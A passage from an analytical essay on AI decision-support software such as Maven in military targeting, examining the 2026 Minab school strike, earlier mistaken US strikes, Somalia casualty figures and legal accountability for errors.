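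No published screenshot or log shows the Minab entry as a planner saw it, so the claim rests on what officials have said. If they are right, the software copied its source accurately, and a test comparing Maven's output with the target database would have found no error because the database was wrong too. The output included the outdated statement that the building was military and omitted an analyst's observation of changes there, which would have corrected it.

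The March accounts give good evidence that humans made and maintained the false label. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that it probably reflected a common human one. Semafor's sources said "Humans — not AI — are to blame". These accounts are often cited as clearing AI altogether, but they don't explain why nobody caught the label in February, and relying too much on software would also be a human mistake.

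Whether Maven displayed the warnings about old information with the entry also matters. IBTimes UK places the warnings in MIDB and MARS, and Aydogan places them in the target-development platform. Neither account establishes that Maven displayed them. If Maven showed the label without the warning, it omitted information that a planner needed, but if it showed both, the planner had the information and the failure came later.

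### Whether trust in AI displaced a check

To establish this claim, investigators would have to show that someone would normally have checked the entry but did not, and that they skipped the check because they believed Maven would catch any problem. Bloomberg's report that some staff held that belief supports the last part. The Straits Times, which carried a later Bloomberg article, also reports that Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the attack.

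This is more than speculation, but the public accounts do not identify a check that someone skipped for this reason. The same inaction could have other causes. The staff had only days, the civilian-harm team had almost disappeared, and senior commanders reportedly overrode warnings to save time. A commander in that much of a hurry might have approved the target without Maven. It is also unclear whether the people who trusted Maven handled the Minab entry.

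CNN's account and Bloomberg's can both be true. An officer could see an alert that a record was old without learning that the building was now a school. The officer might then have assumed that Maven compared old records with new intelligence, and taken the lack of any further warning as a sign that the record was still correct. That failure to act would be a form of automation bias. But no witness has publicly described this sequence, and the evidence would also fit an officer simply deciding to accept the risk.

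Whether the staff's trust was unreasonable depends on what they had been told. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* says that such platforms let planners choose their datasets, can flag how recent the data is, and can prompt further checks against newer images. It argues that if the platform received outdated data, someone had failed to configure it properly. According to CNN's sources, however, there were warnings about the data's age, and commanders set them aside. Configuration might still explain why nothing compared the old label with newer images.

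Palantir's denial reasonably answers the claim that its software invented the target, and the published evidence supports it on that point. It answers the claim about trust less well, because a product can work as designed while its users believe that it does more. The supplier may share responsibility if its training or sales material encouraged that belief, but that material is not public. Bloomberg reported that Palantir later developed functions for re-examining the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that in February Maven lacked them or had only a limited version.

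### Where the fact was lost and what could have found it

In the Minab case, information was lost mainly because the analyst's note stayed in a tool that the target database could not draw on. The file also lacked newer images, and the alerts gave at least some commanders a reason to ask about this gap.

The most direct remedy would have been to look at a recent image. The December 2025 image showed people in the courtyard, and viewing it required no access to the analyst's tool. At ten minutes each, seven people could have checked 1,000 targets in three eight-hour days. The actual task was larger because analysts were trying to update thousands of records, and some sites would have needed much longer. Still, a large headquarters could have checked the fixed buildings on the first day's list or left the unchecked ones off.

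The existing alerts were supposed to prompt someone to check the newest image. They would probably have been enough if an officer overriding one had been required to record the image's date and what it showed. Somebody would then have had to open the image, whereas a hurried commander can accept an unknown risk when approval requires only a signature.

Target vetting, the check on whether the supporting intelligence is accurate, is optional under American doctrine, according to The Decoder. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it before the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for formal vetting. Vetting would have helped only if the vetters had gone back to the images or searched other systems, because rereading the database entry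 would have repeated the mistake.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. A shortage of experienced staff would help explain why several reviews left the entry unchanged, but not why commanders overrode the alerts.

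Linking the analyst's tool to the database would have given the longest warning, nearly seven years, but somebody would still have had to act on the analyst's note. An automatic transfer might have put the note at the bottom of a long file still headed "military facility". The link would have worked best if a reported change had suspended the old classification until an analyst confirmed or replaced it.

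Another option was to ask Israel, an ally, but two Israeli officials told The Washington Post that nobody had cross-checked or discussed the target with Israel's military beforehand. This is the check least certain to have revealed the school, because there is no public evidence that Israel knew about it. The school's website was a simpler place to look, and it was open to anyone who searched for what stood beside the base.

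## Comparison with targeting without AI

People wrote the record that listed the Minab school as military and left it uncorrected for years. Albergotti (2026) concludes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Even if he is right about Minab, the general case for AI summaries depends on what they replace.

### The choice of baseline

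Under the same assumptions as before, the software alone misses an average of two of the 20 changed sites in the invented list of 1,000 targets.

| Baseline | Changed sites it misses, on average | Software alone is |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect reader | 0 | Worse |
| The hurried staff | 6 | Better |
| The staff and the software, each searching | 0.6 | Worse |

A perfect reader is a useful standard for measuring a summary's completeness, because testers who plant facts in a file know what that reader would find. But it would be unfair to reject the software for falling short of that standard, since every human staff would fall short too. Even the clinicians' notes described earlier all differed from the consultations in some material way.

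Comparing the software with the analysts it replaces is fairer, but only if the analysts' working conditions were unavoidable. The same staff might find 95 per cent of the reports in a week, but only 70 per cent in two days. A commander who sets the two-day deadline and then praises the software for outperforming tired analysts is crediting it with solving a problem that the deadline created.

The combined baseline, in which staff and software both search the files, is relevant when a force has bought the software and is deciding whether its staff should keep searching. A supplier could truthfully say that the software finds more changed sites than the staff do, even though more sites would be missed if the staff stopped searching.

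All these rates are invented. No public figure appears to exist for how often targeting staff overlook signs of civilian use, so claims that software does better than people at this task lack a human error rate for comparison.

### What software could add

The best argument for AI is that software can at least search everything a military collects, whereas people have never been able to read it all. Staff who leave 190 of 200 reports unopened omit that information just as a bad summary would.

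Albergotti suggests that software might have saved the school by comparing old and new satellite images or by searching the internet, where the school appeared even in Iranian business listings. According to the military experts he interviewed, reviewers look at targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for a computer comparison of images if they notice something odd. But this procedure uses the software only on sites that a person already doubts, and its main advantage is that it could examine every site.

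Suppose an AI system compared images of all 1,000 sites on a list and flagged 300 for changes such as new walls, most of them harmless. At ten minutes each, analysts could check the flagged sites in 50 hours, compared with 167 hours for the whole list. They would also look more closely at the sites most likely to have changed.

The tests by Vals AI are a reason for caution, since Claude Opus 5.5 marked this same school as a target in most trials although the images showed the wall. But they do not refute Albergotti, because the models had to mark targets, which is a different task from comparing images taken ten years apart or searching business listings, and a model might do well at one but badly at another.

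Companies already sell tools for finding civilians near a target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Palantir's Collateral Concern Check Framework, which searches for schools, hospitals and housing within a set distance of a proposed target. It always searches the global no-strike list, but that list can be out of date, so users can add other sources, such as mobile-phone locations or recent photographs. A second Palantir product can scan news reports, aid workers' documents and social media for signs of civilians. A targeting officer then confirms or rejects what it finds.

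Having software search specifically for facts that might stop an attack is a much better use of AI than asking it for a general summary. But the user chooses the search distance, the extra sources and the number of checks. If a school is missing from the no-strike list and nobody has added a source that mentions it, the search finds nothing, and the officer may take this as evidence that no school is there. The magazine's account rests on a company demonstration, which cannot show how often the tools miss civilians in real operations.

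Supporters disagree about when such tools would help. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a group that campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, thinks AI could improve armed forces' record, but she sees a tension between its speed and the need to study the people around a target. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who embraces the tools, says they would not apply to a war with China because the most valuable targets there would be far from civilians. He expects such a war to involve thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day. If he is wrong about where the targets would be, forces would lack the tools in the kind of war where humans check targets least.

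### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, also known as Doctors Without Borders). The crew meant to fire on an insurgent-controlled building about 400 metres away. According to US Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, issued after the official inquiry, MSF had given American officials the correct coordinates and the hospital was properly entered on the no-strike list, but the crew had no ready access to the list during the attack.

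The decisive fact had therefore been correctly recorded in a database, but it did not reach the aircraft's crew. The crew relied on a physical description of the target that also broadly matched the hospital. In effect, the description was a summary that left out what would have distinguished the two buildings. The inquiry also found that the hospital had no recognised medical symbol that the crew could readily see at night.

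Firing began at about 2:08 a.m. From about 2:19, staff of Doctors Without Borders (MSF) told several American officials that the hospital was under attack, but at first nobody was sure who was firing. Messages passed through several levels of command, and the ground commander stopped the attack at about 2:38. The inquiry counted at least 30 dead. MSF puts the number at 42, including 14 of its staff.

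The inquiry blamed human errors made worse by failures of process and equipment, and CENTCOM (2016) adds that fatigue and a high pace of operations contributed. Afterwards the military began loading the no-strike list onto aircraft before take-off. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) also recommended a written procedure explaining which intelligence systems staff would use, how the systems would work together and which command was responsible for key inputs.

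Better software could have prevented this attack, even without AI. A program that compared the gunship's aim point with the coordinates on the list could have given a warning using simple arithmetic. A search like Palantir's might not have given one. If the staff had searched within 300 metres of the intended building, they would not have found the hospital. A 500-metre search would have shown them that a hospital was nearby, but not that the crew was looking at it.

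### The drone strike in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, an American drone attacked a white Toyota and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Operators had followed the car for about eight hours because they believed its driver was preparing another bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the official review. He told reporters in November 2021 that the causes were errors in execution combined with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, which is the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief. He also said the video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the strike, but that this was easy to miss for anyone who wasn't looking for it.

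In Kunduz the crew lacked a fact that others had recorded. In Kabul the operators did not notice the child on the screen, and the video could not show who employed the driver. Software that detects people might have drawn attention to the child, but it would have helped less with the mistaken belief about the driver. If an officer had asked a language model to summarise the suspect's movements, it could have produced an accurate list of stops and passengers that made the suspicion look stronger. It would have been more useful to ask which of those movements also fitted an aid worker's ordinary day, and a human analyst could have asked that too.

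Kunduz is the clearer example of targeting without AI because it happened before Project Maven began. By the time of the Kabul strike in August 2021, the military had been using Maven's image software for years. Both cases show that people lose or misread decisive information, but two notorious failures cannot show how often this happens or how that rate compares with the software's.

### Somalia before and after Maven

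If AI reduces mistakes, one might expect civilian harm to fall where armed forces introduce it. According to Manson, the US military introduced Maven's image software at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined US strikes there before and after that month. Airwars, which records civilian casualties, published the analysis with The Intercept, where it appeared as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the figures, and the last row of the table adds a simple division of them.

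| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians.

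The change in the rate is weak evidence because chance alone could have produced it. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and a little over one in five of 153 is about 32. The difference is about 7 percentage points. If each strike is treated as an independent event, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 4 points lower to 17 points higher.

Shabibi's main claim is that there is no evidence that introducing Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures are consistent with that, but they do not show that Maven caused the rise, and according to the article, other factors contributed.

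The most important of these is a change in the rules. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, but the administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve attacks. It also used private contractors more widely. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes or the harm from each. The looser rules began before December 2017, so they also affected the end of the "before" period, and comparing the two periods does not cleanly separate the old rules from the new ones.

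Other war zones offer some support for this explanation. The Intercept (2025) reported that after Trump relaxed targeting principles in his first term, counts of civilian casualties also rose in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen. The comparison is imperfect because the military also introduced Maven in Iraq and Syria in December 2017.

The number of strikes in Somalia has also followed changes of president more closely than changes in technology. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes there during Barack Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term and 51 in Joe Biden's four years. If Maven had been the main cause of the rise under Trump, the fall under Biden would be hard to explain unless the military had stopped using Maven in Somalia. Airwars, which uses a different counting method, found 64 strikes in a two-year period that began under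 Obama and ended under Trump.

Changes in reporting could also account for some of the rise, because Airwars relies heavily on local reports and its count can increase when more people report deaths, even if no more people die. An archived Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, estimated 91 to 167 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007, based on reports it assessed as fair or that US forces had confirmed. US forces had confirmed only five. The minimums for the four years in Shabibi's analysis add up to 104, more than the page's minimum of 91 for the whole campaign. The new analysis must therefore include reports that the earlier estimate left out, or use revised records. Either could be reasonable, but if the additional reports were concentrated after 2017, they would exaggerate the rise.

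Adjusting for the number of strikes would also fail to isolate Maven's effect, because one of Maven's purposes is to find more targets and some of the extra strikes may be a result of the software. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* quotes a US official called Moore, who says of a later campaign that the military had been using computer vision and had "certainly had more opportunities to target". Comparing harm per strike would therefore hide any deaths from strikes that would not have happened without Maven. If total deaths were compared instead, Maven's effect would wrongly include deaths from strikes that the new rules would have produced anyway.

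During the 2019 US special forces raid on the compound in Syria of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost his right arm, said that he and the two friends killed beside him were farm labourers going home. The military rejected his claim. If he was right, the software was better than people at finding vehicles and two civilians died as a result, but a test that counted detected vehicles would have scored this as a success.

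Somalia was also an unusual place to introduce the software. Maven's models had first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from there, which should have helped them. But Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts, and early models often performed badly in new terrain. The results are weak evidence about current versions, and weaker still about written summaries, because the software labelled images.

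A better study would compare strikes that used AI with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same months. This would require the military to know which strikes used AI. Airwars (2026) reports that a spokesperson said the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes. If so, a claim by the military that AI has reduced harm would be no better supported than the opposite claim by its critics. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the published reply gives no figures.

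### How fewer errors per strike can mean more deaths

Even a study that found fewer mistakes per strike would not show that fewer civilians had died. The number of wrong strikes is the number of strikes multiplied by the share that are wrong:

- without software: 100 strikes × 2 per cent = 2 wrong strikes
- with software: 1,000 strikes × 1 per cent = 10 wrong strikes

The software halves the error rate from 2 to 1 per cent, but wrong strikes rise from two to ten because the number of strikes rises from 100 to 1,000. To keep wrong strikes at two, the error rate would have to fall to 0.2 per cent. In Somalia, where strikes rose by a factor of 2.4, deaths per strike would have had to fall by about 58 per cent to keep total deaths level.

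Recent campaigns are much larger. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. The error rate is unknown, but a 1 per cent rate would mean 135 wrong strikes.

Defenders of AI can reply that the example assumes the software caused the extra strikes. If the force would have carried out 1,000 strikes anyway, the software cut the wrong ones from 20 to 10 and spared civilians. If the government fixed the size of the campaign beforehand, the lower error rate is a gain. But where staff use the time they save to find more targets, as B. described in Gaza, the better baseline is the smaller campaign that would have happened without the software.

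Extra strikes may also save lives by destroying launchers or shortening a war. Deptula recalled that restrictive rules once led the United States to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asked how many people died as a result. Nobody can answer that, but restraint can lead to deaths. The argument weakens as the target list grows if commanders attack the most valuable targets first, because later strikes achieve less but still put civilians at risk.

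The law of war's rules on precautions and proportionality apply to each attack and do not limit how many lawful attacks a force may carry out. If a force carries out more attacks, total civilian deaths could rise even if its commander checks every target more carefully than before.

Albergotti thinks AI may prove safer overall but accepts that it could also make "deadly errors at scale", partly because one fault in a program can affect every file. Twenty analysts who each overlook one school in a hundred probably do so for different reasons. A program that misses the same share on average might overlook schools only when a report uses a local spelling, and then miss every school in a district where that spelling is normal. Once someone finds the fault, engineers can correct it in every file at once, which is easier than changing the habits of 20 people. But if analysts no longer read the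 reports themselves, nobody might find it until after a strike.

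## Who answers for an error

If the major attacks the warehouse and kills the families in the queue, he may tell investigators that the summary did not mention them. How much that helps him depends on who is accused and under which rules. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, notes that public commentary often confuses three questions: whether a strike violated IHL, whether it was a war crime, and whether any particular person is criminally liable. An attack can breach the duty to verify without anyone having committed a crime.

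### Four kinds of accountability

| Kind | Test | Is "the summary did not say so" an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | People acting for the state breached a rule that binds it | Rarely, because the reports behind the summary also belong to the state |
| Individual criminal liability | A person did the forbidden act with the required state of mind | Often, if the person honestly knew nothing more |
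| A superior's liability | Subordinates committed a crime that the superior knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | Not if the superior had reason to ask |
| Discipline and compensation | Domestic rules, such as neglect of a military duty | Not if the duty was to look beyond the summary |

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which binds the United States, also requires a state that breaks its rules to pay compensation "if the case demands". Nobody has to prove which officer was at fault. The drone crew, the analyst, the major and the office that bought the software all work for the same state, so it cannot defend itself by saying that one of them failed to tell another. The state could still argue that no feasible check would have found the April report.

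Criminal liability is personal and usually depends on what the accused knew. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects. A major who sincerely believed he was bombing rockets did not intend to bomb families. If he had seen the families queuing on live video, the summary would not excuse him, because he would have known they were there.

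A superior can be liable for failing to control subordinates who commit crimes. Just Security describes the Rome Statute's test as actual knowledge, or conscious disregard of information that clearly indicated the violation, but that is the test for civilian superiors. For a military commander, the statute requires only that the commander "should have known" in the circumstances. A general who had heard complaints that the software overlooked civilians would therefore be in a weaker position than a defence minister who had heard the same ones. But if the major made an honest mistake that was not a crime, the general cannot be liable for it as his superior, however poor the supervision was.

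Dereliction of duty, an offense under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice (the American military's criminal code), has a lower threshold than a war crime. Prosecutors must show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, if only through neglect. They do not have to show that anyone meant to hit a civilian building. Just Security considers this a more realistic route for Minab than a war crimes charge. But Article 92 covers only service members, so it would not cover a civilian analyst at an intelligence agency or an engineer at Palantir.

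The United States brought no criminal charges over either of its best-known mistaken strikes in Afghanistan. After the Kunduz strike, the military took administrative or disciplinary action against 16 people. It accepted that some of them had broken the law of war but did not call the attack a war crime, a term it said is typically reserved for intentional acts. It paid about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured. After the Kabul strike, the inspector general found no violation of law, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. It offered the family condolence payments, which governments make without admitting liability.

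### Honest and reasonable mistakes

A mistake is honest if the person held the false belief. It is reasonable if a careful person in the same position would have believed the same thing. The major's belief that the warehouse contained only rockets could be honest but unreasonable, because he spent 20 seconds on the file and could easily have checked further.

*Mistakes of Fact When Using Lethal Force in International Law*, written for EJIL: Talk! after Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in 2020, explains that under the Rome Statute a mistake of fact excludes criminal liability only if it negates the mental element of the crime. If the crime requires an intention to attack civilians, an honest mistake negates that intention, even if the mistake is unreasonable. The major could therefore be innocent of that crime but guilty of dereliction.

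If an officer suspected that an AI summary was incomplete but refused to open the underlying reports for fear of what they would show, the officer would have a much weaker claim to an honest mistake. Many legal systems treat such deliberate ignorance as knowledge, or as something close to it.

Lawyers disagree about how a mistake affects the state's responsibility. Just Security describes the duty to distinguish as objective, which means the target must actually be a military objective. On this view, the attack on the families breaches the law even if the major was careful. The United States considers the duty met if the attacker believed, reasonably and in good faith, that the target was a military objective. EJIL: Talk! found a significant gap in the legal literature on such mistakes, so neither view is settled. Under both views, the attack breaches the law if the major had time to check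 but relied on the summary alone, because his belief was then unreasonable.

### Whether recklessness is enough for a war crime

A reckless person is aware of a substantial risk and takes it without justification. A negligent person fails to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed. Negligence alone is not enough for the war crime of attacking civilians, but lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is.

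Additional Protocol I supports including recklessness. It classes "wilfully" attacking civilians as a grave breach, the most serious kind of violation, and the Red Cross commentary on the treaty says "wilfully" includes recklessness. The Yugoslavia tribunal adopted that interpretation in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo.

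The Rome Statute supports a narrower view because it uses the word "intentionally" and requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) also notes that the case for recklessness rests mainly on international tribunals' judgments, although states have the primary responsibility for trying offences committed in war. A state that never accepted the tribunals' reading can deny that this reading is customary law. Recklessness is therefore a reasonable basis for a charge under the law the Yugoslavia tribunal applied, but a doubtful one at the International Criminal Court.

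The *Letter of Over 100 International Law Experts on Iran War*, republished by AALEP, says that the Minab strike could be a war crime if evidence emerged that those responsible were reckless. Marta Bo, writing for the Asser Institute, explains how poor verification could supply that evidence. A failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but a gross failure can help to prove intent, knowledge or recklessness. She thinks the failure in Minab was so apparent, and its result so foreseeable, that targeting staff could hardly deny having at least accepted the risk.

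Trust in software complicates her inference. An officer who believed that Maven would catch outdated records may not have noticed any risk, which would make the officer negligent at most. Automation bias could therefore be a defence to recklessness, especially if the summary was persuasive. A warning on the screen would weaken that defence, because an officer who dismisses it has at least been told about the risk.

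It is harder to judge a commander who knows how often records are wrong but not which ones. Suppose a commander waives warnings on 300 old records, knowing that about 1 in 50 is wrong. On average, six will be wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 99.8 per cent. The commander could call the 2 per cent risk for any single target small, although the list almost certainly contains a mistake.

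The rules apply to each attack separately, which favours the commander. But whether a 2 per cent risk of bombing civilians was justified also depends on how hard it would have been to avoid. Checking all 300 records for ten minutes each would take 50 hours, or a little over six eight-hour shifts. If the staff had that time and none of the targets was urgent, the commander could hardly justify taking even a small risk with a full school. No treaty gives a percentage at which a risk becomes substantial.

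### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to select the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency, but its staff used a poor method to locate the agency's street address. The databases that should have revealed the mistake did not contain the embassy's current location. American officials later said that an intelligence officer had raised doubts about the location with colleagues, but the attack went ahead.

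In 2000, the committee that reviewed the campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor advised her not to investigate the embassy bombing. In its view, the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. The committee also wrote that commanders have a duty to set up an effective intelligence system, and that the mental element for unlawful attacks is intention or recklessness, not simple negligence.

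Wrong information from the CIA excused NATO's leaders in 1999, and an officer who relied on software might argue that wrong information from a machine should excuse him too. The comparison has some force, since a commander may be equally unable to detect false coordinates whether a person or a program produced them. But NATO's leaders relied on officials whose job was to identify the target and who could be called to account for doing it badly. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers. When software omits a fact, nobody is accountable in the same way unless the armed force has made someone responsible for checking the software's output.

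The committee also thought that a few failures did not prove precautions inadequate if the precautions had worked in a very high percentage of cases. This reasoning could help an officer who used well-tested software, but not a force that had no measured success rate to cite.

In Minab, a commander who saw only the Defense Intelligence Agency's label would be in much the same position as the leaders in 1999. The senior officers who reportedly overrode alerts about outdated records would be in a different position, because they had been warned that the information might be unreliable.

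The committee's opinion is also a weak precedent because it was advice on whether to open an investigation, not a judgment after a trial, and because the committee relied mostly on public documents, including NATO's own statements. Even without a trial, the United States apologised and agreed to pay $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead.

### Whether AI leaves nobody responsible

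The philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm caused by machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Adapted to AI summaries, the argument runs:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a harm only if they could have foreseen and prevented it.
2. Nobody can foresee what a learning system will leave out of a particular summary.
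3. Software cannot bear blame or punishment.
4. So when an omission leads to civilian deaths, nobody is responsible.

Few people would dispute the third premise for present systems. The argument is weakest in the step from the first premise to the second. A bus company that never tests its brakes cannot foresee which bus will crash, but it can foresee that one may, and people rightly blame it if one does. Similarly, an armed force cannot predict that a summary will omit the flour queue, but it can measure how often the software misses reports of civilian use and decide what its staff should check.

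The argument was also developed for machines that act without a human decision. With a decision-support system, several people make choices that an investigator can examine separately.

| Person | Choice to judge | Possible excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Approved the attack from the summary alone | The enemy was about to fire |
| Database manager | Left a ten-year-old label without review | Superiors had refused requests for more staff |
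| Procurement official | Bought the software without testing it for omissions | Another agency had run a sound test |
| Developer | Hid conflicting reports behind a count of sources | The buyer had insisted on that design |

A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, examines Minab on the view that the duty to verify covers every stage of targeting. It concludes that if the military used Maven to select the school, verification was inadequate when the building was classified.

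Courts do not always rule on choices that could be judged. Relatives of passengers killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims because American law bars lawsuits over combat activities in wartime. A company that supplies targeting software might have a similar defence against victims' claims, though its customer could still cancel the contract or sue for breach.

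The argument for a gap in responsibility is more convincing if it is limited to criminal punishment. The manager could be a little careless, the official a little too trusting and the commander too hurried, without any of them being reckless. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) calls this diffusion of responsibility a risk factor in itself. Responsibility can be diffused without AI, as the Belgrade case shows, but AI adds suppliers and data teams to the people who may each leave the checking to someone else.

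### Knowledge that reaches no single person

Even people who reject the idea of a responsibility gap have difficulty with cases where the relevant facts are spread among several people in an institution. Suppose an analyst knows that families use a warehouse but not that anyone plans to attack it. A technician knows that the analyst's notes do not reach the targeting software, but has never heard of the warehouse. A major knows that the attack is tomorrow and sees no sign of civilians. A single person who knew all three facts and let the attack go ahead would be at least reckless, but it may be that none of these three people is.

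When several people each know part of the facts, criminal law does not normally add their knowledge together and attribute the total to one of them. This is fair to an officer who could otherwise go to prison for what two strangers knew. But it also means that an organisation's worst failures can lead to the weakest criminal cases, because each person knows less when the facts are widely scattered.

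A superior's liability does not solve the problem, because it requires a subordinate's crime and there may be none. State responsibility works much better, because the state had all the information and its breach of the duty to verify can be shown without proving that any one person knew everything. The state would owe compensation for the breach, although taxpayers would pay it and the people who ran the system might face no consequences.

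The best candidates for discipline are officials who knew that two intelligence systems were not connected, had the authority to connect them and did nothing for years. They made a choice, even if they didn't know which building would be hit as a result. In Minab, the 2019 note and the gap between the databases make it more promising to look for such officials than to ask only who approved the final list. If an official asked for money to connect the systems and was refused, investigators should turn to whoever refused.

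If officers are liable only for what they know, a force also has an incentive to keep its systems separate, because officers cannot be held liable for information they never receive. Giving a named person the duty to find and report the resulting gaps in information would reduce this incentive, because that person could be disciplined for failing to look.

### The UN mission's findings on Minab

On 17 September 2026, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported that it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed a war crime in Minab. The Human Rights Council set up the mission in 2022 to investigate abuses by Iran's government, and most of those accused in the same report were Iranian officials. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that the mission interviewed 73 people for the whole report and used satellite images, photographs, videos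 and expert advice. The mission cannot try anyone, and "reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal conviction requires.

According to Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children*, the UN mission first concluded that the school was the missiles' intended point of impact, based on the repeated hits. It then found that the building was clearly civilian, citing its murals, signs and playgrounds, and that there was no evidence of military use. It therefore concluded that the United States had breached the rules on distinction and precautions.

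To find a war crime, the mission also had to establish the attacker's state of mind. Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex* quotes its statement that the failure to update the databases and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The mission said the United States had attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". *UN Report* (2026), an article by Kyle Anzalone on the anti-war site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission as saying that the United States acted "wilfully", with recklessness as the mental element. The mission therefore took the broader view in the dispute about recklessness.

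This reasoning is weakest where it moves from negligence to awareness. A careful analyst would have seen the murals and playgrounds, but their presence does not show that anyone did. The mission also cited public statements by American leaders, and Common Dreams recalls Hegseth's promise to dispense with "stupid rules of engagement". Such statements may help explain why staff took fewer precautions, but they do not show that anyone knew of a risk at this building. The reported alerts are better evidence of awareness, if an investigator can show that the person who approved the school's entry saw one.

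*UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that, according to the mission, the United States relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This fits poorly with the other accounts. If "the site" means the school, someone had a recent reason to examine the building, which strengthens the case for recklessness. If it means the neighbouring base, the intelligence does little to explain why the school was on the list.

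The mission's choice of crime is also open to question. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in March the mission found Israel's 2025 strike on Evin prison in Tehran to be the war crime of "intentionally directing attacks against a civilian object". For Minab, it chose the crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that kills or injures civilians or damages civilian objects, which avoids having to show that American officers knew the building was a school. But an indiscriminate attack is, broadly, one that is not or cannot be directed at a specific military objective, and the missiles in Minab apparently went to a precise point that officers believed was military. One could reply that aiming precisely at an unverified building does not amount to directing an attack at a military objective. This is arguable, but it comes close to treating every serious failure of verification as an indiscriminate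 attack.

Some critics of the mission's report do not defend the American campaign. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) finds the mission's analysis unconvincing, but its author has no doubt that the United States, Israel and Iran all committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

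The finding also attributes awareness of the risk to the United States, not to a person. No international court can convict a state of a war crime, so a prosecutor would have to identify someone who had that awareness. The mission may have treated facts known to different people as the knowledge of one actor. This possible error matters much less for the mission's finding that the state breached the duty to take precautions, which does not depend on anyone's state of mind. The public evidence supports that finding well but does not yet prove the war crimes finding.

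### The American response and the unreleased inquiry

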